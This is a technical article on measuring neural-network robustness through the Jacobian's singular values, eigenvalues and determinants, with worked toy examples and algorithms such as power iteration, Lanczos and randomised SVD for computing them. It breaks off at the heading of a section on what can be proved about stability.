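# Jacobian and spectral sensitivity analysis of neural networks: singular values, eigenvalues and determinants as measures of robustness

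## The Jacobian, its singular values, eigenvalues and determinant

The Jacobian of a neural network is the matrix of partial derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, evaluated at a particular input. Named after the mathematician Carl Gustav Jacob Jacobi (1804–1851), it extends the slope of a curve to functions with many inputs and outputs. For example, a trained image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel in a photograph and returns a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Its Jacobian describes how the scores respond when the pixels change slightly.

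Researchers study the Jacobian of a neural network largely because a network that classifies ordinary photographs very accurately will often change its answer after an alteration too small for a person to notice. A network with this fault is called brittle, and one without it is called robust. Since a small change in the input has a large effect on the output, derivatives are an obvious place to look for the cause. Spectral sensitivity analysis is the attempt to measure brittleness through the Jacobian's singular values, eigenvalues and determinant. These quantities measure different things, and for the same matrix one can indicate robustness while another indicates brittleness.

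### The first-order expansion

Write f for the network, x for an input and δ for a small change to it. Then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

where J(x) is the Jacobian at x. It has one row per output and one column per input, and the entry in row i and column j is ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate at which output i changes when input j alone changes. The error of the approximation shrinks with the square of the length of δ. For sufficiently small changes, then, the Jacobian governs the stability of a prediction, as Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, put it.

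The approximation holds only for sufficiently small δ, and J(x) alone does not determine how small δ must be. The Jacobian also differs from one photograph to another. Many networks consist of rectified units, each of which outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. A network built only from such units is piecewise linear, so the expansion is exact until δ switches some unit on or off, when J changes abruptly to another matrix.

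The Jacobian can be computed for several kinds of output. Hoffman and colleagues use the logits, the raw scores z that a classifier produces before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Differentiating the probabilities instead may give a very different result. With two classes, the probability p of one class changes at the rate p(1 − p) as the gap between the logits changes. That rate is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so a confident classifier can have large logit derivatives and probability derivatives near zero at the same input. Other studies use a layer of hidden features as the output and ignore the final classification.

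The Jacobian also depends on how the inputs are represented. Image inputs are usually pixel values, and recording brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 divides every derivative by 255. The output cannot be differentiated with respect to words, because there is no small step from one word to the next. A language model replaces each token (a word or a piece of one) with a vector called an embedding, so researchers differentiate with respect to that vector instead. Most small changes to an embedding produce a vector that matches no token, so a large derivative may reflect a sensitivity that nobody could trigger by typing.

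### Singular values: stretching in a single pass

A toy network with two inputs and two outputs might have a Jacobian J with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5). J maps an input change (δ₁, δ₂) to the output change (0.5δ₁ + 10δ₂, 0.5δ₂).

Any matrix J, square or not, has a singular value decomposition J = UΣVᵀ. Geometrically, J rotates its input, scales it along perpendicular axes, then rotates it again (either rotation may include a reflection). The scaling factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values. The singular vectors are the columns vᵢ of V, which are perpendicular input directions, and the columns uᵢ of U, which are perpendicular output directions. They satisfy Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ.

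The singular values of a two-by-two matrix have squares that add up to the sum of the squared entries, and a product equal to the absolute value of the determinant. For J, the sum is 0.25 + 100 + 0.25 = 100.5 and the product is 0.5 × 0.5 − 10 × 0 = 0.25. So (σ₁ + σ₂)² = 101 and (σ₁ − σ₂)² = 100, which gives σ₁ ≈ 10.02 and σ₂ ≈ 0.025. J maps the circle of all input changes of length one to an ellipse about 20 units long and 0.05 units wide. The direction that J stretches tenfold is roughly (0.05, 0.999), which is almost exactly the direction of the second input.

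The largest singular value is the spectral norm of J, the largest factor by which a small input change can grow. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and it reflects the average stretch over all directions. If the input has n numbers and δ is a random direction of unit length, the mean squared length of Jδ is the squared Frobenius norm divided by n. Hoffman and colleagues use the corresponding identity for random directions in the output space. For the toy network, the root-mean-square stretch is √(100.5/2), or about 7.1, not far below the maximum.

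When a network has many inputs, its worst-case sensitivity can be much larger than its average sensitivity. Suppose a network has 3,072 inputs, the number in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, and its Jacobian has a single non-zero singular value of 10. A change in the most sensitive direction grows tenfold, while a random change shrinks to about 10/√3072, or 0.18, of its length. Such a network would be robust to random noise but very vulnerable to anyone who knew the sensitive direction.

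Real networks tend towards this extreme. *Neural Expansion* (2026) examined the hidden representation of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images of that size, and found typically only 10 to 15 singular values significantly above zero. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) summarises such a spectrum by its effective rank, a count of the directions that carry appreciable weight. It calculates this with the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares. The toy network has an effective rank of 101/100.5, barely more than one out of a possible two. But one of the four image encoders whose spectra the paper plots, Barlow Twins, had a nearly flat spectrum.

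The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, about 402 in the example. It measures how uneven the stretching is but not how strong, since multiplying J by a hundred leaves it unchanged. People sometimes confuse it with 1/σ_min, which bounds how far apart two inputs can be when their outputs differ by a given small amount. *Well-posedness of neural turbulence closures and tangent dissipation* (2026), on networks that replace part of a fluid simulation, explicitly distinguishes the two. For a classifier, the risk that a tiny input change flips the answer depends on the large singular values and has little to do with either number.

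### Eigenvalues: the same map over and over

An eigenvalue of J is a real or complex number λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Jv = λv, so that J maps v to a multiple of itself. Only a square Jacobian has eigenvalues, so the network must have as many outputs as inputs. A classifier with 3,072 pixels and ten classes has a Jacobian with ten rows and 3,072 columns. Its input-output Jacobian has no eigenvalues, because Jv has ten entries and cannot be a multiple of v, which has 3,072. Square Jacobians occur, for example, in recurrent networks, where the state has the same size at every step, and in single layers whose output is as long as their input.

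The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, and it governs the long-run effect of applying the same matrix repeatedly. In the toy example both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every change must eventually die away. However, a change of length one in the second input first grows to length 10.01 after one application of J. Its length is 10.00 after two applications, 7.5 after three and 5.0 after four, and it drops below its original length only at the eighth. The Oxford web page *Pseudospectra Introduction* explains that when all eigenvalues are below one in magnitude, the powers of a matrix must eventually shrink to zero but may grow first.

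Such early growth requires a non-normal matrix, one whose eigenvectors are not perpendicular. A normal matrix satisfies JᵀJ = JJᵀ, and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so it hardly matters which of the two is used. The toy matrix is an extreme case of non-normality, with only one eigenvector direction instead of two perpendicular ones. The lecture notes *Eigenvalues and Singular Values* give a less degenerate example, with rows (0, 1/ε) and (ε, 0). Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1 for any ε, and applying it twice returns every vector to where it began. Its singular values are 1/ε and ε, so with ε = 0.01 a single application can stretch a vector a hundredfold.

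Single-pass robustness should be measured with singular values, even when the Jacobian has eigenvalues. Eigenvalues describe whether a disturbance would fade over many repetitions, but a classifier processes an image only once, and the disturbance may already change the answer on that pass.

### The determinant: change of volume

The absolute value of the determinant of a square J is the factor by which J changes volumes, and it equals the product of the singular values. Tel Aviv University's lecture notes *Analysis-III* (2016) point out that the factor by which length changes depends on the direction of the vector, while the factor for volume is the same for every shape. A negative determinant means that J includes a reflection, and a zero determinant means that J flattens at least one direction and so has no inverse.

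In the toy example the determinant is 0.25, so the needle has a quarter of the area of the circle it came from, though it is ten times as long. The matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) has the same determinant and the same two eigenvalues, but it halves every change. The eigenvalues and determinant are therefore not enough to distinguish this matrix from the toy Jacobian, which can amplify a change tenfold.

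For a Jacobian that is not square, the product of the singular values is called the volume factor, and it equals the square root of the determinant of JᵀJ or JJᵀ, whichever matrix is smaller. Like the determinant, it can be small even when the network greatly amplifies perturbations in one direction. For example, a ten-class classifier with nine singular values of 0.5 and one of 100 has a volume factor of about 0.2. If the outputs are probabilities and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the volume factor is always zero, because the probabilities must sum to one and the output therefore cannot move in the direction that would change their sum.

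### Adversarial examples and robustness

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) drew wide attention to the brittleness that these quantities are meant to measure. They called an input an adversarial example if it had been deliberately altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the classifier assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel in its permitted range. The exact minimum is hard to find, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. They found adversarial examples for every sample and every network they studied.

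Random noise did far less damage than these searched-for changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced the accuracy of a small network with two hidden layers to zero. Noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the training images, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5%. A Jacobian with a few large singular values among thousands of small ones would produce this pattern, but Szegedy and colleagues did not measure the Jacobians of these networks. They also found that the altered images caused more errors in other networks than comparable noise did, even in networks trained on separate data, which the Jacobian of one network cannot explain by itself.

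A classifier is robust at x, up to a radius ε, if it classifies x correctly and no change to x of length ε or less alters the answer. This depends on both amplification and the margin, the gap between the top logit and the next. If the toy network's two outputs are logits and the second leads by 0.9, raising the second input by 0.1 flips the answer, because it raises the first logit by 1 and the second by only 0.05. Flipping the answer through the first input alone takes a change of more than 1.8. Multiplying both logits by 100 would multiply every singular value by 100 without changing any decision. A large spectral norm therefore suggests fragility only if it is large relative to the margin and the stretched direction changes the gap between the logits instead of raising them together.

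Because J varies with the input, people also use the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. It can be taken over all inputs (the global constant) or over a neighbourhood of one input (a local constant). *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) says only that networks with smaller constants are "expected to be more robust".

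### Where the idea came from

Researchers began studying a network's input derivatives two decades before adversarial examples, to improve performance on data the network had not seen in training. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, added a term that depends on the Jacobian to the training loss, so that small changes in the input would change the output little. They called the method double backpropagation, and in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992) they reported significant gains on several architectures and test sets. Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991), in *Tangent Prop*, trained the derivative of the output only along chosen distortions, such as small shifts and rotations, that should not change how a character is classified. Bishop (1993), in *Curvature-Driven Smoothing*, also built a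 smoothness penalty from derivatives of the network's mapping.

It was already clear by then that small weights do not guarantee small derivatives. The two coincide in a linear model, but Flake and Pearlmutter pointed out at the end of the decade, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, that in a nonlinear model large weights need not produce large derivatives, nor small weights small ones. They gave a general method for training on functions of the Jacobian and suggested, among other uses, shrinking its largest eigenvalue and optimising its determinant.

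*Contractive Auto-Encoders* (Rifai, Vincent and colleagues, 2011) drew attention to the singular values. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct its input from an intermediate code. Rifai and colleagues penalised the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of that code with respect to the input. The penalty pushes every singular value towards zero, but the need to reconstruct the input keeps them larger in the directions along which the training data vary. The number of large singular values should then show how many independent ways the data can vary near a given example. On MNIST, the contractive autoencoder had the smallest average Jacobian norm of six methods and the lowest test error, 1.14%, while the plain autoencoder had the largest norm and the highest error, 1.78%. Between these extremes, a smaller norm did not always go with a lower error, and all errors were measured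 on ordinary rather than adversarial images.

Szegedy and colleagues then applied spectral analysis to adversarial examples. In a rectified layer with weight matrix W, the output cannot change by more than the spectral norm of W times the change in the input, so the product of the layers' norms bounds the amplification of the whole network. For AlexNet, a photograph classifier with eight layers of weights, they computed bounds between 2.75 and 11 per layer. The product of the eight is about 790,000. They noted that small bounds would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist, but large bounds do not show that any do. The toy matrix shows why. Its spectral norm is about 10, so two such layers in a row, with nothing in between, have a product bound of about 100. Their true combined norm is about 10, because the first layer stretches a change into a direction that the second layer shrinks.

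## How the measures are computed for a trained network

Working with the Jacobian of the whole network avoids the looseness of bounds that multiply the layers' norms, but the matrix is big. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so the Jacobian of a classifier with 1,000 classes has about 150 million entries for a single photograph, which take up 0.6 GB at 32 bits each. Most of the algorithms below therefore multiply J by vectors without ever storing it, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as running the network.

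### Products with the Jacobian

A network with L layers applies L functions in turn, so by the chain rule J = J_L ⋯ J₂J₁, where each factor is the Jacobian of one layer. Computing the Jacobian-vector product Jv means multiplying v by J₁, then the result by J₂, and so on from input to output. Computing the vector-Jacobian product uᵀJ starts with uᵀJ_L and proceeds from output to input.

The products Jv and uᵀJ are easiest to picture in a network of rectified linear units. Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, write the Jacobian of such a network as W_L Z_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ Z₁W₁. The W's are the layers' weight matrices, and each Z is a diagonal matrix with ones for the units that are on for the input x and zeros for those that are off. To get Jv, one runs v through the network with every bias set to zero and every unit kept on or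 off as it was for x. To get uᵀJ, one runs u backwards through the transposed layers with the units kept in the same states.

Automatic differentiation can compute the products Jv and uᵀJ for any network. According to the documentation of JAX, Google's numerical computing library for Python, computing f(x) and Jv together takes about three times the arithmetic of f(x) alone, with one share each for the function, the local derivatives and multiplying those derivatives by v. Forward mode, which computes Jv, keeps nothing for later, so its memory use does not grow with depth. Reverse mode, which computes uᵀJ, needs about the same arithmetic but has to store every layer's activations until the backward pass reaches them. In piecewise-linear networks, Jv can be computed with less computation, no more than about 1.5 times that of an ordinary forward pass according to *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product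 for Deep Networks* (2021).

Jv can also be approximated from two ordinary runs of the network, as (f(x + εv) − f(x))/ε. There is no comparable shortcut for Jᵀu. *JIVE* (2026), a method for making image generators' outputs more varied, computes Jv this way and Jᵀu exactly by reverse mode. A library with only reverse mode can still compute Jv exactly. Since Jᵀd is linear in d, differentiating vᵀ(Jᵀd) with respect to d gives Jv for any value of d. *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020) presents this as a two-line algorithm.

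PyTorch's *torch.func API Reference* (2025), last updated in May 2026, lists `jvp` for Jacobian-vector products, `vjp` for vector-Jacobian products, `jacfwd` and `jacrev` for whole Jacobians, and `vmap` for processing many vectors at once. JAX has functions with the same names. Both libraries also offer `linearize`, which runs the network once at x and returns a function that computes Jv for any v. It suits algorithms that need many products at the same input, but according to PyTorch's *torch.func.linearize* page, it uses more memory than a direct `jvp` because it saves intermediate results.

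### Building the whole matrix

If u has a one in position i and zeros elsewhere, uᵀJ is row i of J, and a v of the same form gives a column, Jv. Building J for the photograph classifier takes 1,000 backward passes by rows or 150,528 forward passes by columns. Rows are the better choice whenever there are fewer outputs than inputs. *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the Jacobian of N training errors with respect to M weights, where rows take N single-example backward passes and columns take MN single-example forward passes.

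Processing the vectors together saves a lot of time. In an example in JAX's documentation, 128 vector-Jacobian products took 70.5 milliseconds in a loop and 3.46 milliseconds with `vmap`, while the time for Jacobian-vector products fell from 80.2 to 1.32 milliseconds. The function in that example has only three inputs and four outputs, so a large network that already keeps the processor busy would gain less. Memory use grows with the number of vectors processed at once, so people often process them in chunks. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) used this method to compute exact Jacobians for the feed-forward blocks of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

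Once J is in memory, a standard routine can compute its singular values. It takes less computation to form JJᵀ, which has only 1,000 rows and columns in the example, and find its eigenvalues, which are the squared singular values of J. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same method for the input Fisher information matrix, which measures, to second order, how far the predicted probabilities move when the input moves. With d inputs and K classes, they replace a d-by-d matrix with a K-by-K matrix that has the same largest eigenvalue. For the photograph classifier, that means a million entries instead of 23 billion. However, squaring the singular values also squares the ratios between them. In 32-bit arithmetic, singular values below about 1/4,000 of the largest are lost to rounding error, which does not matter for the spectral norm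 but can make a condition number or a determinant badly wrong.

Computing the full Jacobian of a network with ten classes takes only ten backward passes. Much robustness research uses CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so the approximations in the next sections save little or no computation in that work.

### The spectral norm

Power iteration finds the largest singular value by multiplying a random vector by JᵀJ over and over:

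```
v ← random vector of length 1
repeat k times:
    u ← J v            # Jacobian-vector product
    w ← Jᵀ u           # vector-Jacobian product
    v ← w / ‖w‖
return ‖J v‖ and v
```

The starting vector is a mixture of the input singular vectors v₁, v₂ and so on. Each step multiplies the share of vᵢ by σᵢ², so the share of v₁ eventually dominates. The toy network's Jacobian J has rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5). If the starting vector is (1, 0), which J halves, one step turns it to v = (0.05, 0.999). ‖Jv‖ is then 10.02, which already matches σ₁ to two decimal places.

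The toy example converges quickly because its second singular value is tiny. At each step, the share of v₂ relative to v₁ falls by a factor of (σ₂/σ₁)². Reducing that share to 1% of its starting value takes 22 steps if σ₂/σ₁ is 0.9 and about 230 if it is 0.99. Estimating the norm σ₁ takes fewer steps than finding the most sensitive direction v₁, because when the two singular values are close, a vector halfway between v₁ and v₂ is stretched almost as much as v₁. Apart from rounding, ‖Jv‖ never exceeds σ₁, so an unfinished run makes the network look more robust than it is.

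The number of steps varies between studies. Johansson and colleagues found a single step accurate enough when they penalised the norm during training. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026), which studies networks that apply one block repeatedly, used up to 10 steps and stopped when σ₁ changed by less than one part in a thousand. Of 1,100 measurements, 98.6% met this criterion, but this does not guarantee that they had converged, since the change between steps can also be small when the iteration is converging slowly. Jaca and colleagues took 50 steps for attention layers, where J covers every token in the text at once and is too large to store.

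Trying many random directions and keeping the largest stretch is a poor substitute for power iteration. In the previous section's network, with 3,072 inputs and a single non-zero singular value of 10, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically be stretched by a factor of about 0.6, whereas power iteration would find the 10 in one step. Zhang and colleagues cite a result, which they credit to Hutchinson (1989), that the chance of a random vector lining up with a given direction falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. They therefore draw their random vectors in the K-dimensional space of classes.

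### Several singular values

Running power iteration on several vectors at once would drive them all towards v₁. Block power iteration prevents this by making the vectors perpendicular again after every step, usually with a QR factorisation, which writes a matrix as the product of a matrix with perpendicular unit columns and a triangular matrix. JIVE uses block power iteration to compute more than one direction.

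Lanczos iteration makes better use of the same products than power iteration because it keeps every vector, not just the latest, and finds the combinations that best approximate the singular vectors. It does this by building a small tridiagonal matrix, with nonzero entries only on and next to the diagonal, whose largest eigenvalues approximate σ₁², σ₂² and so on. When σ₂/σ₁ is 0.9, the standard convergence bound gives about 7 multiplications by JᵀJ, where power iteration needs 22. However, Lanczos requires storing one long vector per step, and rounding errors gradually make these vectors less perpendicular. The same singular value may then appear twice in the results unless the program corrects the vectors as it goes. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) applied Lanczos to a matrix built from derivatives with respect to a network's weights,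 using one forward and one backward pass per example for each product.

Randomised SVD does almost all its work in two batches:

```
Ω ← random Gaussian matrix, n rows and k + p columns
Y ← J Ω                      # k + p Jacobian-vector products
Q ← perpendicular unit columns spanning Y (QR factorisation)
B ← Qᵀ J                     # k + p vector-Jacobian products
return the k largest singular values of B
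```

Here n is the number of inputs, k the number of singular values wanted and p a small surplus, often 5 or 10. The outputs in Y tend to point along the directions that J stretches most, so projecting J onto them nearly preserves the largest singular values. The approximation is good if the singular values fall quickly after the k-th. If they are nearly equal, as in the Barlow Twins encoder, the estimates are too low, but a few extra multiplications by J and Jᵀ before the QR step improve them. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), on fine-tuning large models, includes these multiplications as an option.

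*Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* (2026) compared three ways of finding the 400 leading directions of a Jacobian with respect to a network's weights. An exact decomposition took about 16.4 seconds, block iteration 1.2 seconds and randomised SVD 0.18 seconds. All three led to nearly the same accuracy on the paper's task. That task depends on the space the 400 directions span, which is easier to get right than each singular value.

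### The Frobenius norm

Adding up the squared entries of J gives the exact squared Frobenius norm at a cost of C backward passes, where C is the number of outputs. Hoffman and colleagues estimate it from random projections of the output instead:

```
s ← 0
repeat m times:
    g ← C independent standard normal numbers
    u ← g / ‖g‖
    s ← s + C ‖uᵀJ‖² / m     # one vector-Jacobian product
return s                     # estimate of the squared Frobenius norm
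```

The matrix uuᵀ averages to the identity divided by C over all directions u, so C‖uᵀJ‖² averages to exactly the squared Frobenius norm of J. In the toy network, u = (1, 0) gives 2 × 100.25 = 200.5 and u = (0, 1) gives 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The mean of these two estimates is the correct value, 100.5, but neither estimate is close to it.

Hoffman and colleagues derive the variance of a single projection. In terms of the singular values it is

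2/(C + 2) × (C Σσᵢ⁴ − (Σσᵢ²)²).

The standard deviation of the estimate from one projection is zero when all C singular values are equal, since every direction then gives the same answer. It is largest when only one singular value differs from zero, reaching 122% of the true value for ten classes and 141% for 1,000. Trained networks tend to have a few dominant singular values, so their estimates tend to be noisy. Measuring the squared norm at one photograph with a standard error of 10% might take about 200 projections for 1,000 classes, a fifth of the backward passes needed for the exact value. For ten classes it might take 150, while the exact value would take only ten backward passes.

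The estimator is better suited to training, where errors for different images partly cancel. With 100 images in a batch and one projection for each, the relative error of the batch average is roughly a tenth of that for one image. Hoffman and colleagues found that a single projection produced networks almost identical to those trained with the exact norm. Training took about 1.3 times the usual computation on a small digit classifier, and at most about twice the usual in the cases they observed. Their pseudocode includes the factor C, but the displayed formula for the sample average omits it, which would make the estimate for a 1,000-class network a thousand times too small.

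### Eigenvalues

The usual way to find the eigenvalues of a square Jacobian J of moderate size is to compute its Schur form, J = QTQ*. Q has perpendicular unit columns, Q* is its conjugate transpose, and T is upper triangular with the eigenvalues on its diagonal. The entries of T above the diagonal show how non-normal J is, and they are all zero if J is normal. The toy Jacobian is already in this form, with 0.5 twice on the diagonal and 10 above it. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of rows, and J has to be in memory.

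For larger matrices, Arnoldi iteration finds the eigenvalues of greatest magnitude from Jacobian-vector products alone:

```
q₁ ← random vector of length 1
for j = 1 to k:
    w ← J qⱼ                          # Jacobian-vector product
    for i = 1 to j:
        hᵢⱼ ← qᵢᵀ w
        w ← w − hᵢⱼ qᵢ                # remove the part along qᵢ
    hⱼ₊₁,ⱼ ← ‖w‖
    qⱼ₊₁ ← w / ‖w‖
return eigenvalues of the k-by-k matrix of the hᵢⱼ
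```

Arnoldi iteration adapts Lanczos to matrices that are not symmetric. It compares each new vector with all the earlier ones, so each step takes more memory and arithmetic than the last. Its early estimates can also be misleading when the matrix is non-normal. For the toy Jacobian, starting from q₁ = (0.707, 0.707), the first step gives an estimate of 5.5, though the only eigenvalue is 0.5. The second step gives the exact eigenvalue because the matrix is only 2 × 2, but running Arnoldi for thousands of steps on a large network is impractical.

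A more basic difficulty is that the eigenvalues of a non-normal matrix can change a great deal when the matrix changes slightly. If the zero in the toy Jacobian becomes ε, the eigenvalues become 0.5 ± √(10ε). With ε = 0.025 they are 0 and 1, so a change of 0.25% of the largest entry takes the network from steady decay to the edge of growth. Rounding errors inside an eigenvalue algorithm act like small changes to the matrix, whose size depends on its largest entries. Rounding a number near 10 to 16 bits can shift it by about 0.004, and an ε of that size moves the eigenvalues to 0.3 and 0.7. Singular values are much safer, since none can move by more than the spectral norm of the change.

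Repeating the computation at higher precision and with small random changes to J is a useful check before relying on an eigenvalue. A more systematic check is to compute the smallest singular value of J − λI, which is the size of the smallest change to J that would make λ an eigenvalue. For the toy Jacobian and λ = 1, it is 0.025, which agrees with the calculation above.

Some studies avoid the problem by assuming symmetry. In *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026) examined denoisers, the networks that image generators apply repeatedly to turn noise into a picture. An ideal denoiser has a symmetric Jacobian with no negative eigenvalues. They treat the trained denoiser's Jacobian as if it had these properties too, although they acknowledge that it is not perfectly symmetric. They run block power iteration on J itself, using finite differences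 to compute Jv, and report the lengths ‖Jvᵢ‖ as eigenvalues. This is reasonable for a nearly symmetric matrix, but on the toy Jacobian it would converge to 0.5 and 10.01, which are neither the two eigenvalues nor the two singular values. The published numbers are probably best read as measures of stretching.

### Determinants and volume factors

LU factorisation writes a square J, after reordering its rows, as the product of a lower triangular matrix with ones on its diagonal and an upper triangular matrix. The absolute value of the determinant is the product of the absolute values of the upper triangular matrix's diagonal entries. Programs add the logarithms of these values instead of multiplying them, because the product is often too large or too small for a computer to represent. For example, a network with 3,072 inputs that halves every change to its input has a determinant of about 10⁻⁹²⁵,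 far below the smallest positive 64-bit floating-point number, but the logarithm is about −2,129. Factorising a matrix of that size is quick. For a network that maps a 224-by-224 colour image to another one, J would occupy about 91 GB and take 150,528 matrix-vector products to build.

Some networks are designed so that the determinant of the Jacobian J is easy to compute. If output i depends only on inputs 1 to i, J is triangular and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. Invertible generative networks use layers of this kind.

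For a classifier with C outputs and more inputs than outputs, the volume factor is √det(JJᵀ). Computing it takes C backward passes and a factorisation of a C-by-C matrix. In the toy example, JJᵀ has rows (100.25, 5) and (5, 0.25), so the determinant is 25.0625 − 25 = 0.0625 and its square root is the expected 0.25. This determinant is a small difference between two much larger numbers, and in a larger matrix rounding error could easily exceed it. A QR factorisation of Jᵀ avoids forming JJᵀ, and the volume factor is the product of the absolute values of the diagonal entries of the triangular factor.

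When J is too large for any factorisation, there is a series that needs only products. Write J = I + A, where I is the identity matrix. If all eigenvalues of A are below one in magnitude, then

log det J = tr(A) − tr(A²)/2 + tr(A³)/3 − …

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. To estimate a trace, one draws a vector z whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and computes zᵀAz, which equals tr(A) on average:

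```
z ← random vector of +1s and −1s;  w ← z;  s ← 0
for j = 1 to m:
    w ← J w − w                       # multiplies w by A
    s ← s + (−1)^(j+1) zᵀw / j
return s, averaged over several z
```

Stopping after m terms leaves a bias that averaging does not remove. With 3,072 inputs and eigenvalues of A no larger than 0.5 in magnitude, ten terms leave an error of at most 0.25 in the logarithm. If the eigenvalues can reach 0.9, the error can be about 565. The random probes also add noise, which is severe for non-normal matrices. For the toy Jacobian, tr(A) is −1, but a single probe gives an estimate of either 9 or −11.

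### Settings that change the answer

The network should normally be in evaluation mode, the mode used for prediction. In training mode, dropout switches off random units, so Jv and Jᵀu may come from two different matrices, in which case power iteration is invalid. Batch normalisation in training mode rescales activations using the mean and variance of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images. Johansson and colleagues wanted to penalise the Jacobian during training, so they temporarily held the batch's mean and variance fixed. PyTorch's helper function `replace_all_batch_norm_modules_` makes batch normalisation compatible with `vmap` by deleting the stored averages. The altered network uses batch statistics even in evaluation mode, so it no longer computes the same function as the network used for prediction.

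Programmers also sometimes tell the software to treat an intermediate result as a constant, usually to save memory during training. This doesn't change the network's outputs, but the computed derivatives omit any contribution that passes through that point. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* had to undo this before computing J, and confirmed that the modified network produced exactly the same states as the original.

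A rectified linear unit (ReLU) has no derivative when its input is exactly zero. PyTorch and JAX both use 0 there, which can produce a wrong derivative for the whole function. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1, but both libraries return 0 at x = 0. Natural photographs rarely give a unit an input of exactly zero, but blank backgrounds can in a network without biases. Recomputing the derivatives after shifting the image slightly in value shows whether this affects the result.

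Using probabilities instead of logits can hide sensitivity through rounding as well as through the flattening effect of softmax. In a two-class network, once one logit leads by about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the larger probability to exactly 1 and its computed derivative to 0. Using logits can overstate sensitivity, because a change that raises all of them equally increases the singular values of J but leaves every probability unchanged. Subtracting the average logit from each logit before differentiating removes that component.

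Most image classifiers begin by subtracting a mean from each pixel and dividing by a standard deviation. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Hoffman and colleagues divide by about 0.225. Derivatives with respect to the original pixels, which range from 0 to 1, are therefore about 4.4 times as large as derivatives with respect to the rescaled pixels. Two papers can report norms that differ by this factor for the same network, so a norm is hard to interpret if the author does not say which scale it refers to.

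The number of inputs to measure depends on whether the goal is to estimate an average or to find extreme cases. An average over 100 images may be fairly precise, but if 1% of images have extreme Jacobians, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A few outliers can also skew an average. Jaca and colleagues found that a small number of tokens inflated the mean stretch in the second and third layers of their language model, and also plotted percentile ranges.

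### Checking the result

A finite-difference test catches most mistakes in computing J. It compares Jv, for a random v, with (f(x + hv) − f(x − hv))/(2h). For a smooth function, the difference between the two should fall a hundredfold when h shrinks tenfold. In an example from *Testing Derivatives and Automatic Differentiation*, a University of Illinois course notebook, one component of the error fell from 0.015 at h = 0.1 to 0.00015 at h = 0.01, and to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ at h = 0.00001. For a network of rectified units, the two results agree up to rounding as long as no unit switches on or off between x − hv and x + hv, but they can diverge abruptly once one does.

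If h is too small, the test becomes less accurate, because the two outputs are so similar that rounding error dominates their difference. For quantities of ordinary size, the best h is around 0.004 in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic the test is nearly useless. Jaca and colleagues ran their language model at 16 bits and found that all perturbations below a certain size produced the same response of about 0.0005, a floor set by the spacing between neighbouring 16-bit numbers. It is therefore best to convert the network to 32 or 64 bits before running the test.

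A second test checks that uᵀ(Jv) and (uᵀJ)v agree up to rounding for random u and v. If they do not, the forward and backward products come from different matrices, perhaps because dropout is still on.

The table lists how much computation each method needs for a single input with n components, in a network with C outputs. A pass is one product with J or Jᵀ. Methods that use backward passes must also store the network's activations in memory.

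| Measure | Method | Passes | Memory beyond the network | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Jacobian | One row at a time | C backward (1,000 in the photograph example) | nC numbers (0.6 GB in the example) | Rounding |
| Spectral norm | Power iteration | 1 forward and 1 backward per step | A few vectors | Too low if stopped early |
| Largest singular values | Lanczos | 1 forward and 1 backward per step | One vector per step | Repeated values from rounding |
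| Largest k singular values | Randomised SVD | k + p forward and k + p backward | About 2(k + p) vectors | Too low if the singular values fall off slowly |
| Squared Frobenius norm | m random projections | m backward | One vector | Random error of up to 141%/√m |
| Largest eigenvalues | Arnoldi | 1 forward per step | One vector per step | Unreliable if J is non-normal |
| All eigenvalues | Schur form | n, to build J | n² numbers | Unreliable if J is non-normal |
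| Log-determinant | LU factorisation | n, to build J | n² numbers | Rounding if J is nearly singular |
| Log-determinant | Series with random probes | 1 forward per term and probe | A few vectors | Bias from missing terms, and noise |
| Volume factor (C < n) | QR factorisation of Jᵀ | C backward | nC numbers | Rounding in the smallest singular values |

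## What can be proved from the Jacobian about stability

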